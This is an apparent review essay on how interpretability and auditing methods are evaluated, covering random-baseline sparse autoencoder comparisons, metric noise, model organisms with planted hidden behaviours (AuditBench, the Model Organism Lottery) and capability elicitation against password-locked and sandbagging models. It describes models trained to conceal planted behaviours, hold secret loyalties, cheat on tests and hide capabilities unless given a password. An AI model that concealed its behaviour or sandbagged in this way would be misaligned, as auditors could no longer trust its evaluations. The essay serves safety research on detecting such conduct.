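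For probing, the Frozen Encoder is the cleanest of the three tests, and it had the lowest one-latent score in the table. Chanin went further and randomised a whole SAE, keeping only its L0. The random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks tested, including 0.744 against 0.858 on probing with five latents and 0.694 against 0.790 on interpretability. These scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from noise. But guessing would get about 0.5 on the probing tasks, so random latents achieve about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

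### Identical settings and equal tuning

Korznikov and colleagues used the same training settings for every SAE, which doesn't guarantee that each was equally well tuned. An SAE with a frozen dictionary has fewer parameters to learn, so its best learning rate may well differ from that of an ordinary SAE. They don't report searching for the best rate for either. If poor settings lowered the trained SAE's one-latent probing score by 0.03 more than the Frozen Decoder's, the gap at the best settings would be about 0.06, twice what they measured. The Frozen Decoder could just as easily have lost more, in which case the measured gap is too large.

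The researchers did tune one setting for the baselines, the distribution of the random starting directions. They tried a uniform distribution and one that matched the spread of real activations, and reported the better result for each baseline. The trained SAEs used only the uniform distribution. With that distribution, the Frozen Decoder's probing score was 0.669 instead of 0.692, and its gap to the trained SAE was 0.052 instead of 0.029. Tuning this setting for the baseline alone therefore removed almost half of the gap.

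### What a near-match can mean

A near-match could mean that the metric is weak, that the baseline learned more than its name suggests, or that the trained SAE learned little. In the last case, a good metric should give the two similar scores. This explanation deserves some weight because the BatchTopK SAEs that the same researchers trained on artificial data recovered almost none of the true features. It can't be the whole explanation, though, since their TopK SAEs did well on the equal-frequency version of those data and still scored close to their frozen versions on real activations. Comparing the frozen baselines with well-tuned public SAEs would help separate the explanations.

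A metric can also work in one setting and fail in another. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder run failed completely, with zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the chosen fact but preserve all the others. Almost every SAE tested on that model, trained or frozen, scored within a few points of 0.5. These close scores are strong evidence against using the metric on that model, but they contain almost no information about what the trained SAEs learned.

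When a method performs about as well as a random baseline, researchers need other evidence that it learned something, but the result doesn't prove that it learned nothing. A large gap is more informative, though the interpretation of either result depends on which part of the method the baseline randomises.

Some researchers build the random baseline into the score. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched the latents of SAEs for image models to concepts that people had labelled. Larger dictionaries got better matches simply because they had more candidates, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They report that, of the metrics they tested, only their own reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Other teams have yet to confirm this, but the subtraction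 takes little effort and would suit most probing benchmarks.

### Scoring the same SAE again

Chanin's audit covered six of the SAEBench evaluations. He first scored one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any variation in the scores came from the metric.

The spurious correlation removal (SCR) metric starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example texts in which all the doctors are men. It switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) metric trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, and switches off the latents that matter most to one of them. It then measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others. For both metrics, researchers choose how many latents to switch off, usually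 10.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that noise alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Both scores are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. The usual multiplier for a 5% test is 1.96, but that assumes an exactly known noise level. With an estimate $s$ from only five runs, the multiplier rises to 2.78:

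$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For probing with one latent, $s$ is 0.009 and the threshold is 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder was 0.029, measured with the same kind of test on the same layer of the same model. This is below the threshold, so scoring each of them once could not have shown which was better.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. The multiplier falls to about 2.27 with three runs per SAE and about 1.46 with five, according to the audit's own formula. The paper's printed values, 1.6 and 1.0, are too low. Three runs would lower the threshold for this metric to 0.020.

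These thresholds cover only the noise from rescoring an SAE. A claim that one training recipe beats another also has to allow for differences between training seeds. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, the trained SAE's one-latent probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, nearly three times the noise from rescoring. The gap of 0.029 was not significant in their own test.

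### Whether scores follow quality

A score that is steady across repeated runs can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the SAEs with how well their directions matched those of the true features. The test left out automated interpretability and causal editing because they need real text.

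Probing did reasonably well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of task. But on the easiest tasks, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 even though their dictionaries varied widely in quality, so a better dictionary could hardly score higher.

SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with dictionary quality when 10 latents were turned off, but −0.64 when 500 were, so better dictionaries tended to score worse at the higher number. A perfect dictionary also scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR at its usual setting. TPP scores had a correlation of about zero with dictionary quality at that metric's usual setting.

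Chanin next tracked four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. When the script switched off 50 or more latents, both TPP and SCR fell during training for all four SAEs. At SCR's usual setting, the SCR score fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

A falling score isn't proof of a bad metric, because some things do get worse with training. SAEBench reports that absorption does. For SCR with many latents off, though, the artificial data also suggest that the metric is bad, and the two tests together make a strong case against it. The evidence on TPP is more mixed. With 500 latents off, TPP fell during training but had a correlation of 0.60 with dictionary quality. The correlation rose to 0.71 when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to include, which is hard to explain if TPP measures what an SAE has learned. Chanin recommends using neither metric.

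### Telling close variants apart

People who tune an SAE usually compare versions that differ in one setting. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAE variants that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used, with three seeds for each. He then split the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

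Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the variants clearly. Four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of latents alive. The others were two versions of probing on 113 datasets and one causal editing score. On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, a different variant won on each of the three seeds. Picking winners at random from the four variants would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 metrics, so nine is consistent with uninformative rankings.

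The four variants may also have been about equally good, in which case a metric's failure to separate them would not be a flaw. They differed consistently in reconstruction, but nobody knows whether they differed in feature quality. The experiment still shows that a single run of most of these benchmarks can't guide a choice between variants like these.

### Tuning against a noisy score

If a score falls as SAEs improve, choosing settings to maximize it tends to select worse SAEs. For example, a researcher who kept the BatchTopK SAE checkpoint with the highest SCR would tend to keep an undertrained one. That SAE would be less well tuned for everything the researcher cares about, and a larger search would produce this result more reliably.

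The best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are all equally good. If the noise is roughly normal, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the true value. For TPP with 50 latents turned off, that adds about 0.04 to a score of 0.094. The researcher could report a 40% improvement over a baseline scored once, without having improved anything. Scoring the chosen SAE again with new seeds would remove most of this bias if the noise comes from the evaluation. If luck in training also contributed, the researcher would have to retrain the SAE as well.

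When the settings do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. With normally distributed quality and noise, the expected share is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance in true quality between settings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. For SCR at its usual setting, differences between Chanin's four variants made up 9% of the total variance. Taken at face value, this means that about a tenth of an apparent gain would survive a second look. The share rises to about a sixth if one ignores the changes between checkpoints, some of which may be real. For probing on 113 datasets with one latent, the corresponding shares are 27% and 77%. A researcher who has to choose settings by one score would do much better with the second metric.

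### The variance of automated interpretability scores

Automated interpretability looks steady in the table above, but van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They varied four parts of the scoring pipeline: the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts from it, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. They compared the effects with that of changing the SAE design, using SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and four versions of the score.

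In every case, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE design did. For one version of the score on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share in any case was 11%, and there the choice of texts accounted for 50%. Comparing the sum of four pipeline choices with one design choice overstates the result, and three designs are few for estimating a variance. Even so, the draw or the texts alone often accounted for more variance than the design.

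Scores for individual latents were especially unstable. For most versions of the score, the ten best latents on one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best on another draw about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, the version that Heap and colleagues mainly used, was unreliable under every change, even a rewording of the description. This weakens any conclusion about particular latents in the random-transformer study. It matters less for the overall result, which is based on averages over 100 latents and also held for a second version of the score.

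The two studies of noise are compatible because Chanin averaged over 1,000 latents and kept the pipeline fixed. Averaging over that many independent latents reduces random noise about 32-fold, so an SAE's mean score can be steady even when the scores of individual latents are not. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of changing the collection of texts or the language model, which can shift all the scores together. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the mean of one version ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections of texts. A difference of that size between two papers could come entirely from the pipeline. Comparing a new SAE with a published one therefore requires scoring both again with the same texts, prompts and models, which takes far less compute than training either.

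## Models with planted behaviours: the method, its user or the test model

Researchers can also create a test with a known answer by training a real language model to have a hidden behaviour, such as recommending Italian food whenever possible. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour then tries to identify it, usually with interpretability tools. Researchers call a model trained for this purpose a model organism.

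Marks and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with human teams in 2025, and three of the four teams found the planted objective. A team can take each test only once, because it then knows the answer, so researchers increasingly use AI agents as investigators. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding many conversations with the test models.

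Testing a tool on a model with a planted behaviour is closer to practical use than testing it on synthetic data, but a failure has more possible causes. The tool may be unable to detect the behaviour, its settings may be poor, or the investigator may misread useful output. The training that planted the behaviour may also have made it unusually hard to find. In other cases, training may make the behaviour so easy to find that a weak tool looks good.

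### One behaviour, many training recipes

To measure how much the test model matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same behaviours in many different ways. They chose three harmless ones: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, and trained 61 models with seven recipes:

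- Transcript distillation trains the model on conversations that display the behaviour.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on texts, such as news articles, that convey the behaviour indirectly.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer an answer with the behaviour over one without it.
- Integrated DPO puts such pairs of answers into the large preference dataset from OLMo's own training, where they make up less than 2.5% of the data.

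The researchers ran each of the first three both with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, so each counts as two recipes. They also made 96 "students", each a clean copy of one base model trained on answers from a version of the other base model that had the behaviour.

A model that shows its planted behaviour more often is probably easier to audit. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until the versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often on relevant prompts.

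They then ran four interpretability methods, mostly on the difference between a model's activations before and after the behaviour was planted. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Steering adds the difference to the model's activations, which exaggerates whatever training changed. The logit lens turns the difference into a list of tokens, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers.

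Success depended heavily on the training recipe. With activation oracles, the success rate averaged 41.1% on the trained models and 16.3% on their students. Students of DPO-trained models were the hardest, at 5.6%. Integrated DPO was nearly always among the two hardest recipes for oracles and steering, but otherwise the ranking of recipes varied with the behaviour, the base model and the method. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a behaviour, sometimes made it easier to find. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the differences.

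The logit lens results for the submarine behaviour in OLMo show how a setting and a recipe can interact. The score is the total probability the lens gives to relevant tokens among its top 100.

| Training recipe | Behaviour rate | Score at layer 14 | Score at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed data | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
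| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed data | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The model trained on unmixed transcripts has the lowest score at layer 14 and the highest at layer 15, where its score is about 200 times higher. Someone who tried only layer 14 might have blamed the logit lens or the recipe for a failure caused by the choice of layer. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this by reporting the best layer for each model. This favours the methods, because an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't tell which layer gives the best answer.

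### Why the SAEs dropped out

Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results. They used one public Gemma Scope 2 dictionary with 16,384 latents, trained on the original gemma-3-1b-it at layer 22, and took descriptions of the latents from Neuronpedia. For each of 12 trained models, they listed up to 150 latents whose activation had risen most compared with the original model. A language model that was told the planted behaviour then judged which descriptions were relevant to it.

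To estimate how many latents would look relevant by chance, they also used the submarine judge on the Italian-food models and vice versa. They set a noise floor that chance alone should exceed about 5% of the time. On 50 prompts unrelated to the behaviours, only one of the 12 models exceeded it, with 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. One such result among 12 models is unsurprising even if the SAE has found nothing.

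On prompts about military subjects that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models scored above the floor. The dictionary therefore does have latents for submarines, and training made them more active in the relevant context. This helps only an auditor who already suspects that the behaviour concerns military subjects. On food prompts, only one of the seven Italian-food models scored above the floor, and it did so on only one of two measures.

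The main score may also be unsuitable for an SAE because it is the share of the listed latents that are relevant. A dictionary with one clean latent for submarines would score about 0.007 on a list of 150, even if that latent came first. About nine of the 150 would have to be relevant to clear the floor. A second score gives more weight to latents with larger increases, and no model cleared its floor on the unrelated prompts either, which partly answers this objection.

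The exclusion looks more like a result of untuned use than a limit of SAEs. The researchers tried one dictionary at one layer but ran the other methods at two or three layers, and they say their conclusion is specific to this set-up. Leaving the SAEs out was reasonable in a study about test models, but it shouldn't count as another comparison that SAEs lost. A fairer trial would choose the layer, width and descriptions on the Italian-food models and then test those choices on the submarine models. It could also include SAEs trained on the altered models' activations, in case the original dictionary has no latent for what training added.

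### Test models that training has damaged

Narrow training can damage a model in ways that also affect how well interpretability tools work on it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-audited 19 of the Lottery models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat answers. However, the 19 models share a few recipes and behaviours, and a recipe might damage a model and independently hide its behaviour.

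A second experiment partly deals with this problem. *Pando* (2026) provides 720 models, each trained to follow a secret decision rule, for example about whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues took 80 of them and trained new models on the same rules with DPO. The new models kept more of the base model's chat score than the originals, which had kept only 85.7%. The logit lens improved most for the rules where retraining had restored general ability the most. Differences in difficulty between the rules can't explain this, because each comparison uses two models with the same rule. The change of training method could still have affected the logit lens in some other way.

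Wang and colleagues recommend moving a damaged model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}.$$

At $q = 1$ the model keeps all of the new training, and at $q = 0$ it is the original model. Running a tool at several values of $q$ where the behaviour remains equally strong would test more directly whether damage was limiting the tool's performance.

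### AuditBench: a good tool and an agent that doesn't benefit

Szablewski and colleagues used fixed procedures to run each tool and score the results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, instead gave the tools to an agent that chooses its own actions. Their 56 main test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either transcripts or synthetic documents, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to it. The milder method used only examples of good concealment (SFT), while the other also used confessions as examples of what to avoid (KTO).

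The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every test model in each of 13 configurations.

| Investigator's access | Success rate |
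|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, agent writes the inputs | about 35% |
| Text completion, helper model writes the inputs | 58.0% |
| Prefilling, helper model writes the inputs | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the test model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the model's answer. The interpretability tools did worse than either method used with a helper. On models trained with documents and the milder concealment training, the tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on the KTO models they lowered it by almost four points. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any kind of model.

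Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and straight away made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether individual outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

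They give three explanations. Agents used some tools too little, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion they never called it. Noisy tools also distracted agents from better strategies. For example, a model steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated them. Finally, agents sometimes saw good evidence without reaching the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE had latents about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

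### Misuse or poor settings?

Leaving aside cases that chat alone would solve, a tool leads to a correct answer only if the investigator uses it, the output contains evidence, and the investigator draws the right conclusion:

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{used}) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{used}) \times P(\text{identified} \mid \text{evidence}).$$

Under-tuning mainly lowers the middle factor, and a poor investigator lowers the other two. If an agent uses a tool in only a third of its runs, the tool can't help in more than a third of them, whatever the tool's settings.

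But settings also affect how easily the investigator can interpret the output. Sheshadri and colleagues chose a honesty-steering strength of 0.75 based on how much evidence the tool produced without the agent, while keeping the text coherent. At that strength, the agent scored 13 points lower than with chat alone. At a strength of zero, the tool would return two ordinary answers, and the agent would presumably do about as well as with chat alone. Judged by the agent's success, the tool was badly tuned, although the result is also consistent with the agent being distracted by noise.

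The helper model is just as hard to classify. It gives the agent no new kind of access to the test model, but it raised success with text completion from about 35% to 58%. One could attribute that gain to better use of the same tool or to a better-designed tool.

For SAEs, the two kinds of test also used different inputs. The tests without the agent took latents from one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received latents from 50. If the agent did worse with the larger set, it may have interpreted the latents poorly, or the extra prompts may have added mostly noise.

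Changing one thing at a time would help separate these causes. If a stronger agent succeeds with the same tool output, that output contained the evidence and the first agent missed it. If the same agent succeeds after someone retunes the tool, the settings were at least part of the problem.

### Controls that separate the causes

Using several test models for each behaviour guards against blaming a tool for one difficult model. In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51.3% on models trained with documents and the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. A benchmark with only one of these groups would have made the tools look much better or much worse. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so part of the difference may come from behaviour strength rather than from how well the training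 hid the behaviour.

Researchers should tune a method's settings on some test models and score it on others. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing the tools, but their published results include those models. Their example of SAEs helping is one of the 12, a model sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. This shows that SAE output can help an agent, but it is weak evidence that the same settings would help on a new model.

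None of the 12 models in the development set had KTO training. The poor results on KTO models could mean that the settings don't transfer, or that those models are harder to audit with any settings. The interpretability tools also gave almost no benefit on transcript-trained models with the milder concealment training, even though the development set included some of them, so a lack of tuning on similar models can't explain every failure. Retuning on a few KTO models and testing on the rest would largely settle which explanation is right for KTO models.

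A researcher who knows the planted behaviour can check whether there was anything to find by training a probe to detect it in the activations the tool reads. The probe should distinguish the altered model from the original, and also from a model with similar training but no planted behaviour, because otherwise it may be detecting other effects of the extra training. If the probe succeeds where an SAE fails, the signal is present and the SAE or its settings are at fault. If both fail, the result is poor evidence against the SAE. The AuditBench judge that looks for strong evidence provides a similar check on the agent, because it can show that a tool's output contained a clue the agent missed.

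The person or model making the guess shouldn't know the answer. In the Lottery, a language model that hadn't been told the behaviour guessed it from the output of the oracles and of steering, and a separate judge compared the guess with the truth. For the logit lens, the judge knew the behaviour and marked the relevant tokens. Recognising relevant tokens is easier than working out the behaviour from them, so the logit lens scores aren't directly comparable with the others.

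Szablewski and colleagues also gave the blind investigator unsteered answers. The investigator could often identify the submarine behaviour from these answers in the OLMo models trained on documents, so they excluded those models to avoid crediting steering with what the unsteered answers already showed. *Pando* addresses the same problem by varying whether its models explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all, which helps to separate what a tool reveals from what an auditor could learn by asking the model.

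Even careful researchers can plant behaviours they did not intend. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some test models continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts they scanned, almost all from KTO models. They traced it to the training data, where on average 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments.

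## What capability elicitation teaches

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities face a problem similar to that of testing interpretability methods. If a model fails to break into a test computer, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to get a model to perform its best, and a model that scores low for lack of it is under-elicited.

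An evaluator chooses the prompt, the tools, the sampling method and whether to fine-tune the model, much as an SAE user chooses the layer, the latent, the steering strength and the training recipe. Most of these choices don't change what is being tested, but fine-tuning changes the model and retraining changes the SAE, so a higher score afterwards is harder to interpret.

The terms "observed score" and "ceiling" have close counterparts in capability elicitation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when tested, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask for French words in English but can't include a French–English dictionary. "Reasonable" has the same role here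 as "permitted" in the definition of a ceiling, and is just as open to dispute. Proving that a capability is absent is also as hard as proving that a method has a low ceiling.

### One model, two scores

A recent case shows how much a test set-up can affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, and it scores models on how efficiently they play compared with people. In September 2026 its maker, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what information it keeps between turns. ARC Prize published both columns of scores below in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model launched.

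| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation to fit the context window. The headline scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score is the best of six runs, but the worst of the six still scored 96.7%. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

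The table also shows that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. More effort makes a difference of up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but only about three with the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested different effort levels only with the Standard harness could have concluded that Astra needed more reasoning, when it mostly needed access to its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the older GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the harness tested them under conditions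 they had not been trained for. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

Both of Astra's scores can be right because they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. In the terms of the first section, Astra's ceiling on these games is at least 99.9%, and its shortfall with the Standard harness was at least 37 points.

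Mixing the two questions gives a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, a lead of 55 points rather than the 92 suggested by the mismatched pair.

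Even the like-for-like comparison doesn't rank the models by their best possible performance. Sol's score nearly tripled on the public games with better settings, so its 7.8% must also understate what it can do. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built. If several models can get close to 100% with a suitable harness, the benchmark can no longer show which of them is capable of more, and the Standard scores mainly measure how well each model performs without its usual memory.

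The choice of which harnesses to permit therefore matters. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposed barring harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and allowing general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged a "potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but finds it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. A similar rule for SAEs would allow any general training recipe and bar recipes designed around the test's concepts.

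### Hiding a capability and getting it back

Nobody knows how well Astra could do on a harder task, so the ARC example can't show how much of a capability elicitation usually recovers. To create cases where the target is known, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and a good elicitation technique should get close to that score without the password. Testbeds for SAEs use the same idea, but with planted features instead of a planted capability.

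They used four tasks with pretrained models: writing code, solving maths problems, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code.

| Elicitation technique | How much of the hidden performance came back |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Nearly all, except on code critiques |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B | More than Llama-7B's own score, but often far less than the password score |
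| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations from one subject area | Usually as much as with demonstrations from all areas, though less reliably on MMLU |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the weak answers of Pythia-1B | Most of it on code and critiques, much less on maths |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from random tokens | None |

Fine-tuning needed very little data. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Its multiple-choice answers are single letters, which give the model much less to learn from than full solutions.

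Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, because it reinforces the correct answers among those the model produces. A model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solves a maths problem, so there are few correct answers to reinforce. Reinforcement learning failed on maths because of this starting point, even though the model still had the capability.

The elicitation techniques in these experiments could be under-tuned too. On code critiques, performance after fine-tuning on reference answers stayed well below the password score. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead fine-tuned on demonstrations written by the strong model whose answers they had hidden, the gap nearly disappeared, so the problem was the reference answers rather than fine-tuning itself. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but had trouble getting it to work and used simpler algorithms. If they had tried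 only PPO, they might have reported that reinforcement learning can't recover hidden capabilities.

How easily a capability can be recovered depends partly on how the researchers hid it. In a toy task with very small models, capabilities hidden from the start of training took two to four times as much data to recover as those hidden by later fine-tuning. Before hiding a capability, the researchers had usually trained the strong model on the task, which may have made the capability unusually easy to recover. One demonstration may not be enough to elicit a capability that a model was never trained to display.

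### Elicitation without knowing what is hidden

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation by people who, unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, did not know which models were sandbagging, meaning concealing what they could do. One team prepared five models. Two of them, named Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless they received a password. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had unusual behaviors meant to look suspicious. A second team then had to identify the sandbagging models.

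Cedar hid its ability on many tasks, while Oak did so only on computer-security challenges. The table includes some results from after the game, when the researchers knew the answers.

| Technique | Where a model was hiding a capability | Where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 8 points for Oak; Cedar gained less than some honest models | Gains often as large or larger |
| One correct demonstration of the same task | Cedar went above its password score every time; Oak gained about 35 points | 10 points in two cases, and far more at tic-tac-toe |
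| One correct demonstration of another task | Cedar gained 17 points on security challenges and 41 at tic-tac-toe; Oak gained almost nothing | 10 points in one case |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No gain | No gain |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Best score 9% above the starting score on average | 4% above |

Most evaluators would try prompting first, but it was the least trustworthy technique. The second team tried sixteen system prompts and worked examples, and some honest models improved with prompts that had nothing to do with the task, including Bible verses. Different models responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use one model's gains to judge another's. The team relied mainly on prompting and reading the models' answers, and it classified one of the five models correctly.

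With permission to train the models, it got two right. It ran out of its 80 hours before it could train any model on a task that uses tools, the kind of task on which Oak's ability was hidden. A later run recovered that ability from a single demonstration. The earlier run missed Oak because its search budget was too small, and without the later run, a report of the game would have made the technique look weaker than it is.

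The failure of training against refusals is less conclusive. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it worked, including Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). They tried other settings after the game without success, but note that earlier researchers had often used training requests much closer to the test questions. The result is therefore evidence against training against refusals on unrelated requests, but provides little evidence about the technique in general.

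The measured gains from demonstrations are probably a little too high, because the team trained for many passes over one example and kept the version that scored best on the evaluation itself. With one attempt at each of the 78 security challenges, a score has a standard error of up to about 6 points, and picking the best of several versions adds to the apparent gain. This could account for part of a 10-point improvement in an honest model, but not for all of Oak's 35-point improvement.

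### What evaluators ask for

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asks evaluators in its example protocol (2024) to elicit the model's capabilities on one set of tasks and then run it on another, with a suitable token budget and number of runs. This is the same precaution as tuning an SAE on some test models and scoring it on others. It would have removed the bias from picking the best version in the sandbagging game.

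METR doesn't assume that elicitation will find every capability, so its protocol adds a safety margin for those that the developer could unlock before the next evaluation, or that criminals could unlock after stealing the model's weights. The margin is in effect an estimate of how much the elicitation missed. In a companion report, METR used agents built on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large the gains from later work might be.

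*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and counts anything from careful prompts to external tools as elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a stricter standard, in which the developer replaces the people or models it can't trust with "bounding adversaries" that are at least as dangerous. If the replacements can't cause serious harm in the test, the originals shouldn't be able to either. Redwood Research warns that this bound can fail when methods of training or using a model improve after the test.

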